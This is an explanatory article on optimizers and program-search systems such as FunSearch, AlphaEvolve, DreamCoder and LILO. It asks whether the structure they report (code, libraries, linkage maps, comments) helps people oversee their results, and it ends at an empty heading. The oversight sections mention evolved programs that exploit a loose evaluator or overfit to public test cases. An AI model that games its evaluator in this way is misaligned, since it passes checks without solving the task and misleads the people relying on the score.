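# Optimizers that report the structure they discover, and whether this aids oversight

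## What does it mean for an optimizer to report the structure it finds?

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that scores well on a stated objective. Examples include gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making small changes to its numerical weights, and evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary their best candidates. An optimizer's hypothesis space is the set of candidates it can return. An evaluator, which may be code or data, scores the candidates. The result is what the optimizer finally returns for use, such as a program, a formula, a policy or a design.

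Most machine learning methods produce a result that works without explaining how it works. Some also supply reported structure, an explicit account of the parts of a result or a problem and how they fit together. This can be readable code, a formula, a causal diagram, or a map of which variables depend on each other. How much such an account helps people check an AI system's work depends on what it describes and whether the description is true.

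Sorting a list of whole numbers is a convenient small example because everyone agrees on the correct answer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The hypothesis space was every possible setting of the network's weights. The evaluator was a loss function that penalized the network for giving a low probability to the correct next number. The network learned to sort within roughly the first hundred training steps, and the result was a set of matrices. Researchers who analyzed the matrices found a recognizable method. One part of the network directs attention to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the number just written, and another part copies that number to the output.

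By contrast, a written program can sort a list by taking the numbers one at a time and inserting each into its place among those already in order. The numbers handled so far are in order after every insertion, so the whole list is in order once none remain. This argument holds for lists of any length and numbers of any size. The network comes with no such argument. Its vocabulary has no symbol for 51, so no setting of the weights could sort a list that contains 51. Its performance also depends on the spacing of the numbers. During one stage of training, the loss fell on lists like the training lists but not on lists whose numbers were closer together.

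An optimizer could also have found the written program if it had searched over programs and run each one on test lists. Either way, the evaluator would establish only that the result passed its tests, but a reader could also check the program itself.

### Search and design

Writing about AI safety in 2020, Alex Flint used the sorting case to distinguish two ways of engineering things, search and design. Search constructs a candidate, evaluates it, and repeats until one ranks high enough. Design alternates construction with factorization, which means rearranging what has been built into parts that people can describe briefly. For example, a programmer might write one long function, notice that part of it finds the lowest point of a curve, and move that part into its own function with a one-line description. The programmer can then remember the description and forget the details.

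Three of Flint's definitions build on one another. A helpful story is an account of an artifact that is both simple and accurate. Simple means easy for a human to understand, not necessarily short. Accurate means that someone who treats the artifact as if it were as simple as the story will not be harmed or surprised. An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of extra construction.

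The last definition is much more demanding than the one before it. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs is easy to turn into an abstraction layer, since the story "put in a picture, get back a label" is simple and mostly accurate. But the network is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody can tell such stories about its parts. A car is a comprehensible artifact because a driver can ignore the engine, while a mechanic can open the engine and find parts that have their own manuals.

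Flint argued that search leaves out factorization because it does not need it. Comprehensible candidates are a tiny share of most hypothesis spaces, and an evaluator that scores only performance does not favor them. This describes the procedure fairly, but gradient descent can still produce a model with distinct parts. In the sorting network, Urdshals and Urdshals found that the two attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the list) came to handle separate ranges of numbers. A measure of the model's complexity fell when this happened. The division appeared even after they removed weight decay, a standard technique that people credit with pushing networks toward simpler solutions. But gradient descent did not produce a description of the parts, and the parts changed with the data. On lists with smaller gaps, one head ended up suppressing the copying that the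 other head did. Flint hoped to solve the problem of unreadable results by automating design itself. The other methods in this subject are more modest and mostly keep the search, but arrange for it to produce something readable.

### Four kinds of report

The report may be the result itself. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has a language model write short programs, runs and scores them, and puts the best ones into the prompt for the next round. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) applies it to a puzzle about sorting whole numbers into classes so that no class contains two different numbers along with their sum. The winning program is both what people use and an account of how it works. But that account covers little of the whole system, because only the function that ranks which class to try first evolves. The solver that calls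 this function, the check for illegal placements and the scoring code stay fixed.

An optimizer can also build a model of the problem to guide its search. The standard example is a linkage map, which records which variables are linked, meaning that the best value of one depends on the value of another. The search can then change linked variables together and leave the rest alone. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (2024) does something similar with fragments that recur in good candidates. The algorithm assembles new candidates from these fragments, and a user can read the same fragments as reasons why a candidate is good.

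Each arrow in a causal graph is a claim that one quantity in the world directly influences another. An arrow from a gene to a patient's response to a drug means that altering the gene's activity would alter the response, whether or not anyone tries it. Unlike a program, a causal graph is not run, and it need not have helped any search.

The remaining kind is commentary, such as comments in code, which accompanies the result but plays no part in its operation. *MuEvo* (2026) describes a method called Evolution of Heuristics that makes commentary a formal part of every candidate. Each candidate consists of a plain-language description, a piece of code, and a score obtained by running the code.

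These kinds can overlap. In *MeEvo* (2026), the language model attaches an explanation of its design choices to each piece of code, and a later stage feeds the accumulated explanations back to the model as material for new code, so the commentary also guides the search. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) splits each program into its named functions and constants after every evaluation, which made the search faster and more consistent. This usefulness is some evidence that a report captures real structure, but a search can also benefit from a description that is partly wrong.

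### What a report can be true of

A report is true of the result if it correctly describes how the result works, true of the problem if it correctly describes how the data or the task is organized, and true of the search if it correctly describes why the optimizer arrived at this result and not another. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms make much the same division. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, treat explaining solutions, problem landscapes and optimizer behavior as separate tasks. *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) lists different techniques for explaining the search process and for explaining the results, and discusses the landscape under a separate heading.

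The best illustration comes from pure mathematics. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of permutations (reorderings of $n$ items) with a large "d-invariant", a number a computer can calculate quickly for any given pair. Their best construction reached $2n-4$ for even $n$. They gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, with an evaluator that averaged the invariant over every $n$ from 10 to 50. After running overnight, it returned a program that produced pairs with much larger invariants. When $n = 2^m$, the invariant was $m2^{m-1}$, which is 80 for $n=32$, compared with 60 from the older construction.

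The program is certain to describe accurately how the result is produced, because it is the code that runs. But any particular line may be unimportant. The program was long, and much of it did nothing. It contained a routine for simulated annealing, a kind of randomized search, which the mathematicians believe almost never executes, and a search over many recursive constructions that always returned the same one. The mathematicians had to find the small part that produced the result.

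That part turned out to follow a short rule, which writes each position as a string of $m$ binary digits and reverses the string, so that position 1 in a list of eight (001) goes to 4 (100). The second permutation reverses the digits and also swaps zeros and ones. Within a few days Ellenberg and colleagues understood why this worked and proved that it works for every $m$. Without the proof, forty-one good scores would not have shown that the report was true of the problem. Such a proof may not always exist. A program also produced FunSearch's record set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, but the same mathematicians have no satisfying explanation for why that set is so large. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) rightly points out that a program is easier to understand than a bare list of points because it describes how to produce them, but knowing how to produce something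 doesn't necessarily explain why it is good.

The winning program gave no indication of how the search had reached it. The logs show that AlphaEvolve arrived at digit reversal twice, by different routes. Earlier programs computed the same permutations, but they scored badly whenever $n$ was not a power of two, and none was an ancestor of the winning program.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from 121 runs of systems like AlphaEvolve. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best program, the researchers sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The typical replay never reproduced the original program, but it recovered 76% of the original score with a different one. Why the search returned exactly this program is therefore largely a matter of chance, but an explanation of why it returned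 something roughly this good might hold up. Checking either kind of explanation takes records and reruns. Tools for this are less developed than one might expect. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) criticizes recent work on the shape of optimization problems for focusing mainly on predicting how well algorithms perform, and less on helping people understand why they behave as they do.

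A linkage map can carry a guarantee about the problem, but the guarantee runs in one direction. Tinós, Przewozniczek and colleagues (2024), in *Iterated Local Search with Linkage Learning*, consider problems whose variables are all 0 or 1. Let $\delta_g(x)$ be the change in score from flipping variable $g$ in candidate $x$, and let $x \oplus 1_h$ be the same candidate with variable $h$ flipped. Their method computes

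$$\omega_{g,h}(x) = |\delta_g(x \oplus 1_h) - \delta_g(x)|$$

and draws a link between $g$ and $h$ whenever this is not zero. If no term of the scoring function contained both variables, the effect of flipping one could not depend on the other, so a single nonzero value proves that the link is real. A zero proves nothing. Suppose the score is the product of three variables. While the third is 0, flipping the other two has no effect on anything, and the method sees their link only if the search happens to visit a candidate where the third is 1. So a missing link means "not found yet" and should not pass for "independent". Older statistical methods, which count how often values occur together, lack even the one-sided guarantee and can report links that do not exist. In both cases the problem in question is the one that the evaluator poses, which may or may not match the one that people care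 about.

Drawing the arrows of a causal graph does not establish that those causal relationships exist in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a related experiment. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They trained a linear model to predict the response, then ranked the genes by importance in two ways. A ranking that credited only the genes the model used recovered fewer of the 40 than one that spread credit among correlated genes. With a model of loan defaults, however, crediting only what the model used was better at showing applicants what to change to lower their predicted risk. An accurate account of a model can therefore be a poor guide to the world. The researchers could count the correct genes only because they had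 chosen them. With a real drug, someone would have to alter the genes and observe the effect, or rely on assumptions about the data.

Nothing guarantees that commentary is accurate. In Evolution of Heuristics, a false description does not directly lower a candidate's score, because the score depends on the code alone. One of the prompts in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) warns the language model that the best code so far may use strategies that the best written "knowledge" leaves out. Programmers have long had the same problem with ordinary comments, and *LLMCup* (2025) lists false assumptions, longer debugging and maintenance mistakes as consequences. Commentary can be checked against a program's behavior, but not reliably. *METAMON* (2025) used a language model to look for contradictions between documentation and program behavior in 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation.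 Of the contradictions it reported, 72% were real, and it found 48% of all the real ones.

### Explaining a network afterwards

All of this differs from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a finished result, usually the only kind of account available for trained networks. Zhou and colleagues caution that such accounts often cover only the neighborhood of one decision, and that they can distort the model's logic because they approximate it. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then explained it with Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among the input variables. One common version of the method gave credit to body mass index, which the model never used, because it correlates with variables that the model did use. Cynthia Rudin and others conclude that people should build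 readable models in the first place. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from post-hoc explanation because it intervenes on a network's components to establish which of them cause a behavior. The work on the sorting network belongs to this field. The field's accounts are better grounded, but they too come after training, from people who had to discover structure that the optimizer never reported.

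### What an overseer would want

Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what an AI system does or produces and can correct it. At a minimum, an overseer would want a report to help predict how a result will behave on untested inputs. Digit reversal allows such a prediction. The evaluator never went past $n=50$, but the proof shows that the invariant of the digit-reversal pair is 192 for $n=64$.

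An overseer would also want to find faults, including faults in the objective. Zhou and colleagues note that an explanation can reveal whether a solution solves the problem or exploits an error in how people defined it. Before using AlphaEvolve, Ellenberg and colleagues ran FunSearch on the same task, and one of its better programs returned three permutations instead of the required two. The evaluator had been silently discarding the extra one. The error was harmless and didn't show in the score, but it was easy to see in the code. A program that scored well by exploiting a looser evaluator might be just as easy to spot for someone who read its code.

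Ruling out harmful behavior requires much more, because it is a claim about every input and so about every part of the result. The mathematicians did not need to check their belief that the annealing routine almost never runs, because their theorem does not depend on it. Someone responsible for a system that can do damage would need to know when the routine runs and what it does then, and they could not learn this from a linkage map with missing links or an unchecked comment.

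## How do searches over programs work, and what does their code reveal?

Program synthesis is automatic search for a program that meets a specification, fits a set of examples or scores well on some measure. The result is code, which people can read as well as run. But the code can contain parts that do nothing, and it can pass its tests without solving the intended task. How likely these problems are depends on how the search proposes and scores candidate programs.

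### Searching from examples

In the classic version, the specification is a handful of inputs with their correct outputs. Someone first chooses a small programming language suited to the task. Suppose the language has four functions on lists: *sort* puts the numbers in ascending order, *reverse* reverses the list, *rest* drops the first number, and *double* doubles every number. A program is a sequence of these functions. Suppose the specification has two examples: [3, 1, 2] should become [2, 1], and [5, 9, 4] should become [5, 4].

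The simplest search, enumeration, tries every program from the shortest up. None of the four one-step programs works. Among the 16 two-step programs, *rest* followed by *reverse* gets the first example right, but it turns [5, 9, 4] into [4, 9]. Among the 64 three-step programs, *sort*, *reverse*, *rest* gets both examples right. It lists the numbers from largest to smallest and leaves out the largest. With only the first example, the search would have stopped at the two-step program, whose code would have accurately described what the search found but not the rule the problem required.

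Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write the general aim as finding the program $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\log p(t \mid \pi) + \log p(\pi \mid \mathcal{L})$$

where $t$ is the set of examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the language. The first term is 0 if the program gets every example right and minus infinity if it gets any wrong. The second is higher for programs that use fewer and more probable functions. Without it, a lookup table containing the examples and their answers would count as a perfect solution. The preference for short programs is a bet that the task has a short description.

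Enumeration soon becomes infeasible, because with $b$ choices at each step there are $b^d$ programs of $d$ steps. The four-function language has about a million programs of ten steps and a trillion of twenty. Adding functions can make the solution shorter, but it also adds choices at every step. Grand and colleagues note that complex tasks can be out of reach if the language lacks a key function, and that too many extra functions make the search intractable. Designing a good language by hand therefore takes a lot of expertise.

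### Learning a library of functions

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, automated part of this design work. Their system begins with a basic language and a collection of tasks, and repeats four steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks and keeps up to five solutions for each.
2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that they share.
3. It adds the most useful fragments to the language as new functions.
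4. It searches again, using the larger language.

Between searches, the system also trains a neural network to predict which functions a task is likely to need, so that the next search tries promising programs first. The training examples come from earlier solutions and from random programs written in the current language.

A fragment is useful if naming it makes the whole collection of programs shorter. Suppose five programs each contain the same fragment of 8 tokens, where a token is a single symbol such as a function name. Written out every time, the fragment costs 5 × 8 = 40 tokens. Defining it once costs 8 tokens plus 1 for its name, and each of the five calls costs 1, which makes 14 in total. A fragment that appears only once is not worth naming, because it would cost 10 tokens instead of 8. Two appearances are already enough, at 11 tokens instead of 16. If the new function needs an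 input of its own, every call costs at least one more token and the saving shrinks. Grand and colleagues express the same trade-off as choosing the function $f$ that minimizes

$$|f| + \sum_{\pi} |\text{rewrite}(\pi)|$$

which is the length of the definition plus the length of every program after rewriting.

Spotting the shared fragments is harder than counting tokens, because two programs can use the same idea and look different. Early in one run, DreamCoder had two clumsy programs, one that doubled every number in a list and one that subtracted one from every number. Their common part was *map*, a standard function that applies any operation to each item of a list, but it showed only after the programs were rewritten. There were about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite them, too many to write out one by one, so the system stored them in a compact structure in which equivalent pieces share space.

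A library of learned functions can make programs shorter and easier to find, as DreamCoder's sorting program shows. While working through 109 list tasks, DreamCoder built about 20 new functions, many of them from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the maximum, then used the maximum to find the $n$th largest number. Its sorting program collects the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Written with the learned functions, the program takes five calls and is far easier to understand than the equivalent 32-call program in the original language. The search found the short version in under ten minutes, while Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the long version would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

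Library functions capture the structure of a problem to the extent that new tasks need the same functions. On 108 text-editing problems from a competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93% of them. Along the way it built basic vector operations and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force. The library contained concepts physicists use, which is encouraging, but the laws came from exam formula sheets written by people who already thought in those terms.

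A library summarizes the tasks the system has already seen. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) contrasts this with learning from tasks that arrive one at a time, where the learner must choose abstractions without knowing which tasks will come next. A fragment that shortens earlier programs may be useless for later ones.

### Making the library readable

DreamCoder was slow, and its functions lacked meaningful names. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) addressed much of the slowness with Stitch, a tool that searches directly for the function that shortens the rewritten programs most. Grand and colleagues say it is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's own compression step. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) notes that Stitch can guarantee that its choice is optimal but does not use rules about which expressions are equal,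 so it can miss a shared idea when one program has $a+b$ and another has $b+a$.

Grand and colleagues' system, LILO, combines Stitch with a language model. The model first proposes solutions to the tasks, and enumeration then looks for more. After Stitch extracts the shared fragments, the model names and describes each one based on examples of its use. In one run, Stitch extracted an expression meaning "a or e or i or o or u", and the model named it *vowel_regex*. Later programs used "not *vowel_regex*" for consonants. This works for words made only of letters, but "not *vowel_regex*" also matches digits, so a reader who took it to mean "consonant" could be misled.

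The names affected performance as well as readability. On text-editing tasks, the language model alone solved an average of 76% of test problems. This fell to 53% when it had to work with Stitch's unnamed functions, and adding names and descriptions raised it to 63%. Only the full system, with enumeration, matched the model alone, at 77%. On drawing tasks, the full system solved 49% and the model alone 32%, but there were only three runs and the results varied widely.

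The library itself is better tested without the language model. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and ran a plain search over it for a fixed time. The solve rate rose from 22% with the starting language to 64% with LILO's library on text editing, and from 1% to 41% on drawing. The search did not use the functions' names, so the functions must have captured something true of the problem. The names and descriptions were less reliable. Two functions that draw polygons had names about moving and rotating, and one description included a length that doubles, though the code keeps it constant.

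A working library can give a false impression of why a system succeeds. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two language-model systems that were meant to solve mathematics problems by building reusable tools. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved statements, for use in later proofs. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published records of solved problems, only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in more than two. TroVE, which writes Python functions, ended up with 15 learned functions and reused them successfully 3 times in 3,201 test questions.

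The researchers then prevented the systems from reusing anything. On a sample of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer. TroVE, given the same number of attempts per question, did better without reuse on three of the four subjects tested. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute most of the gains to retrying failed steps in LEGO-Prover and to majority voting among many answers in TroVE. The LEGO-Prover test was small, and they suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied for a library to help. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), again found little reuse in LEGO-Prover and suggests that its lemmas were too specific. So even if the lemmas were correct, a reader could wrongly infer from them that the system succeeded by building on earlier work.

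### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose every candidate program. They judge each program by a numerical score instead of a handful of examples, which suits problems where nobody knows the right answer but a computer can check which of two answers is better.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that searches over programs. A person supplies the evaluator and usually a skeleton, a fixed program with one function left to evolve. The system keeps a population of working versions of that function. To create a new version, it puts two existing ones in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of an empty third function, and the language model writes the body. The evaluator runs the new program on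 a set of inputs. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid output, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds it to the population with its score.

Selection favors high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter code. FunSearch also divides the population into separate groups, called islands, so that descendants of one early success do not fill the whole population. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. A typical experiment used around a million samples from the model.

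AlphaEvolve runs the same loop as FunSearch on a larger scale. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve an entire file of several hundred. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It can spend hours evaluating one program and optimize several scores at once. These changes make it more capable, but its longer programs give people much more code to read.

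### Symmetries in the cap set programs

A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. The problem is to find how large such a set can be, and in eight dimensions there are around $3^{1600}$ possibilities to consider. FunSearch's skeleton begins with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns priorities. In four of 140 experiments, it found a function that produced a set of 512 points, a record at the time.

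When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the function, they noticed that a point's priority depended on whether its coordinates at matching positions from the start and the end were equal. This suggested reflections, and they used that idea to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction. They then understood what the set was, but not why it is so large.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If $c_n$ is its size in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate, called the capacity, is the upper limit of $c_n^{1/n}$. Mathematicians can prove a lower bound on the capacity by building an "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. With a second program, FunSearch found a better admissible set with 12 coordinates, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

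The code for this set treated the coordinates in four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; 3, 7 and 11. The researchers suspected a symmetry and confirmed that rotating the three entries within any group turned the set into itself. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with symmetries of this kind. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle up to 24 coordinates, and it raised the lower bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the new bound is still far below the known upper bound of 2.756.

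The check confirmed that the result was symmetric. Looking among symmetric sets also led to a better bound, which is evidence that the symmetry was useful knowledge about the problem. It does not show that the best possible sets are symmetric. Symmetric sets are rare, but they take less code to describe, and FunSearch favors short code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also think that language models tend to write programs with traits similar to those of the human code they learned from. Some of the symmetry may therefore have come from the search rather than the mathematics.

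Reading a discovered program can be useful even when no advanced mathematics is involved, as in online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one by one, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. Several FunSearch programs did this only when the item would fill the bin almost completely, and otherwise chose a bin with more space to spare. A reader can see why, since a small gap may never be filled. In tests with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the common rule. The item sizes followed a particular statistical distribution, and the advantage may not carry over to very different ones.

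### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, using it in two ways, most often in what they call search mode. In this mode, the evolved program searches for a mathematical object rather than describing one. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates.

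Search mode is efficient, but people cannot easily interpret the programs it produces. An object may have passed through a long series of programs, where the early ones made large changes and the later ones made fine adjustments. Reading the last program explains little, because it started from an object that the others had already improved. People can still study the object itself, and one such object inspired a new paper, but others are not much help either. For a problem about how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, search mode lowered the best known upper bound on a constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032, but the functions that achieved this were highly irregular.

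In generalizer mode, the program must produce a good object for any problem size $n$, and the evaluator scores it on many sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues used this kind of evaluator when AlphaEvolve found the digit-reversal rule. A program cannot do well on many large cases by storing a separate answer for each, so it has to contain some rule. Georgiev and colleagues call this mode more challenging, but it produced some of their most exciting results, including one construction that other AI systems then proved correct.

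Showing AlphaEvolve less data also helped when researchers wanted readable programs that worked for a wide range of sizes. Letting it see earlier solutions only for small $n$ appeared to encourage more fundamental ideas. The contrast between the modes matters for oversight because it comes from how people set up the task. The same optimizer can return a rule that someone can study or a long chain of searches that hardly anyone could follow, and the chain of searches often performs better on a single hard case.

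### How Tao simplified the Nikodym construction

One of AlphaEvolve's generalizer programs concerned Nikodym sets, which are defined on a $d$-dimensional grid with $q$ positions along each dimension. Arithmetic on the grid wraps around as on a clock or follows a similar finite system. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

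Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes what happened next. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's program left out the points on eight curved surfaces, given by $z = x^i y$ for every whole number $i$ from −4 to 4 except 0. Each surface has about $q^2$ points, so the set had about $q^3 - 8q^2$ points. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, replaced the limit of 4 with an adjustable one and produced an argument, but not a full proof, that about $2q^2 \log q$ points could be left out. When the mathematicians examined this argument, they saw that leaving out points at random would work equally well and was easy to prove. AlphaEvolve's surfaces therefore seemed unnecessary at that stage.

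They turned out to contain a better idea. What matters is how often a typical line misses a surface entirely, because only lines that miss every removed surface are still usable. For a surface of degree $D$ (the highest power in its equation, counting all variables together), the chance should be about

$$\delta_D = 1 - \frac{1}{1!} + \frac{1}{2!} - \cdots + \frac{(-1)^D}{D!}$$

This fraction is 1/2 for degree 2, 1/3 for degree 3 and 3/8 for degree 4, and it approaches about 0.37 as the degree grows. AlphaEvolve's surfaces had degrees up to 5, so most of them were worse than necessary. If every surface has degree 2, each new one removes only half of the remaining lines. Every point has about $q^2$ lines through it, so one could remove about $\log(q^2)/\log 2$ surfaces before running out of lines. That would leave out around $2.89\,q^2 \log q$ points.

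This estimate was flawed because a line that meets a degree-2 surface usually meets it twice, so a point on a removed surface has few usable lines. Tao fixed this by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures individually. This let him prove a figure of about $2.44\,q^2 \log q$ in three dimensions, which improves on the coefficient of 2 from random deletion. He left the coefficient of 2.89 as a conjecture. He wrote the proof himself but credits the AI-generated constructions and rough arguments as instrumental in finding it.

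The program therefore reflected only part of the problem's structure. Its general idea of removing surfaces with simple equations does beat random deletion, but the particular surfaces and their higher degrees were unnecessary. Nothing in the code distinguished the useful part from the rest, and an expert needed several steps to separate them.

In a related experiment in two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre sets without hints. After the researchers told it that sets of size about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ were possible, it found several. Someone reading the winning programs could not tell that this hint had made the difference. Because the constructions were explicit, another mathematician, Ferdinand Ihringer, was later able to recognize one as a special case of a known construction.

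### What evolution adds to the code

Successful cases like these attract attention and may not be typical. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs, which give a broader picture. The runs used four AlphaEvolve-like systems, five language models and 16 tasks (six in mathematics and ten from programming contests). Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. Besides replaying prompts, the researchers examined how the code changed, whether the changes were needed, and whether better scores meant better programs.

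In the typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program repeated lines that the search had deleted earlier from that program's ancestors. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one mathematics run, a program set a cooling rate of 0.99992, and the next version changed it to 0.99988. Within five rounds the search had restored the old value, and it later deleted and restored that value again. Pelleriti and colleagues call the repeated lines identical in their main text, but an appendix explains that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing, so the rate of exact repetition is lower.

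A language model sorted every edit into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200. Adjusting constants was the most common type, but the edits most likely to raise the score added or removed an outside software library, made the code faster, or replaced a core part of the algorithm. The best final program was typically only six generations from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests, and most of the other programs in a run contributed nothing to it.

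The search records show a few useful changes and a lot of wasted effort, though someone who saw only the final program might imagine a hundred rounds of steady refinement.

To find out how much the later changes mattered, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of mathematics runs, froze their structure, and let a standard tuning method adjust the numerical constants, usually about six, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score from the whole run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. The most striking case was a problem about spreading points out in a triangle, where evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

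Over a mathematics run, the typical best program became a third longer and gained 70% more numerical constants. In 13 of the 15 cases, an earlier, simpler program with better constants could have scored at least as high, so anyone trying to learn from evolved code might wrongly credit the extra parts for the higher score. The experiment does not prove that the later parts were useless, because the researchers did not tune the final programs in the same way.

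The contest tasks tested whether the programs solved the problem in general or only did well on the cases used to score them. The systems saw only scores on public test cases during the search, and the researchers then scored the programs on the private cases that the contest organizers use. Of 30 combinations of system and problem, nine improved on both sets, nine improved on the public cases but got worse on the private ones, and twelve showed no change on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public cases. According to the main text, two of the four systems had an overfitting rate of 30% or more, but the appendix's counts give three.

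The code of an overfitted program is a poor guide to the task, and overfitting can't be detected from a rising score on the public cases. A reader might notice that a rule in the code fits those cases too closely, but scoring the program on new cases is simpler and more reliable.

### Programs as hypotheses about behavior

Researchers can also evolve programs to describe how a person or system behaves, but it is much harder to know whether these descriptions are right than to evaluate the earlier programs, which were meant for use. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Their data included 129,087 moves by 411 people against 15 computer opponents, all of which a player could exploit by tracking their patterns. Four language models played 90,000 moves each under similar conditions: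 Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B.

AlphaEvolve then searched for a program that could predict each player's next move from the game so far. The starting program gave each move an equal chance. The evaluator rewarded accurate prediction on games not used to fit the program's constants, and simplicity, measured by a standard estimate of how hard code is to understand. The evolved programs predicted far better than a leading hand-designed model of human play. They also matched a neural network on two of the five groups of players, including the humans, and beat it on the other three.

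Many programs of very different complexity predicted about equally well, so for each group Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. All five chosen programs combined a record of which moves had worked with a model of the opponent, and they differed mainly in the opponent model. The program for humans tracked only how often the opponent played each move, which takes three numbers. The Gemini programs tracked how often each move followed each possible previous move, which takes nine, and the GPT 5.1 program used 27. The researchers suggest that this difference explains why the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did.

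The researchers write that the programs are not "ground-truth, mechanistic accounts" of how the players decide, and treat them as hypotheses that fit the data. The results support this caution. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's players almost as well as their own, even though one program kept 27 numbers about the opponent and the others kept nine. Accurate prediction therefore does not show which structure a given player uses, or whether it uses either. A stricter or looser threshold for choosing the simplest program could also have selected one with different parts.

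There is still evidence that people and these models behave differently. The program for humans predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted humans worse than the human program did. These results give much weaker support to a claim about what happens inside the players. Wang and colleagues propose checking that claim by looking for the opponent model in a language model's internal activity.

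## How does symbolic regression find a formula, and how often is it the right one?

Ordinary regression starts with a formula that a person has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the form of the formula as well as the numbers. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) compares this with how Johannes Kepler studied thirty years of astronomical observations and found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Scientists can read a formula this short and compare it with existing theories.

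People can judge a formula found by symbolic regression by its numerical fit (how close its predictions come to the data) or by symbolic recovery (whether it is algebraically the same as the formula that generated the data). A formula can fit the data very well and still be the wrong description of the problem.

### Evolving a formula

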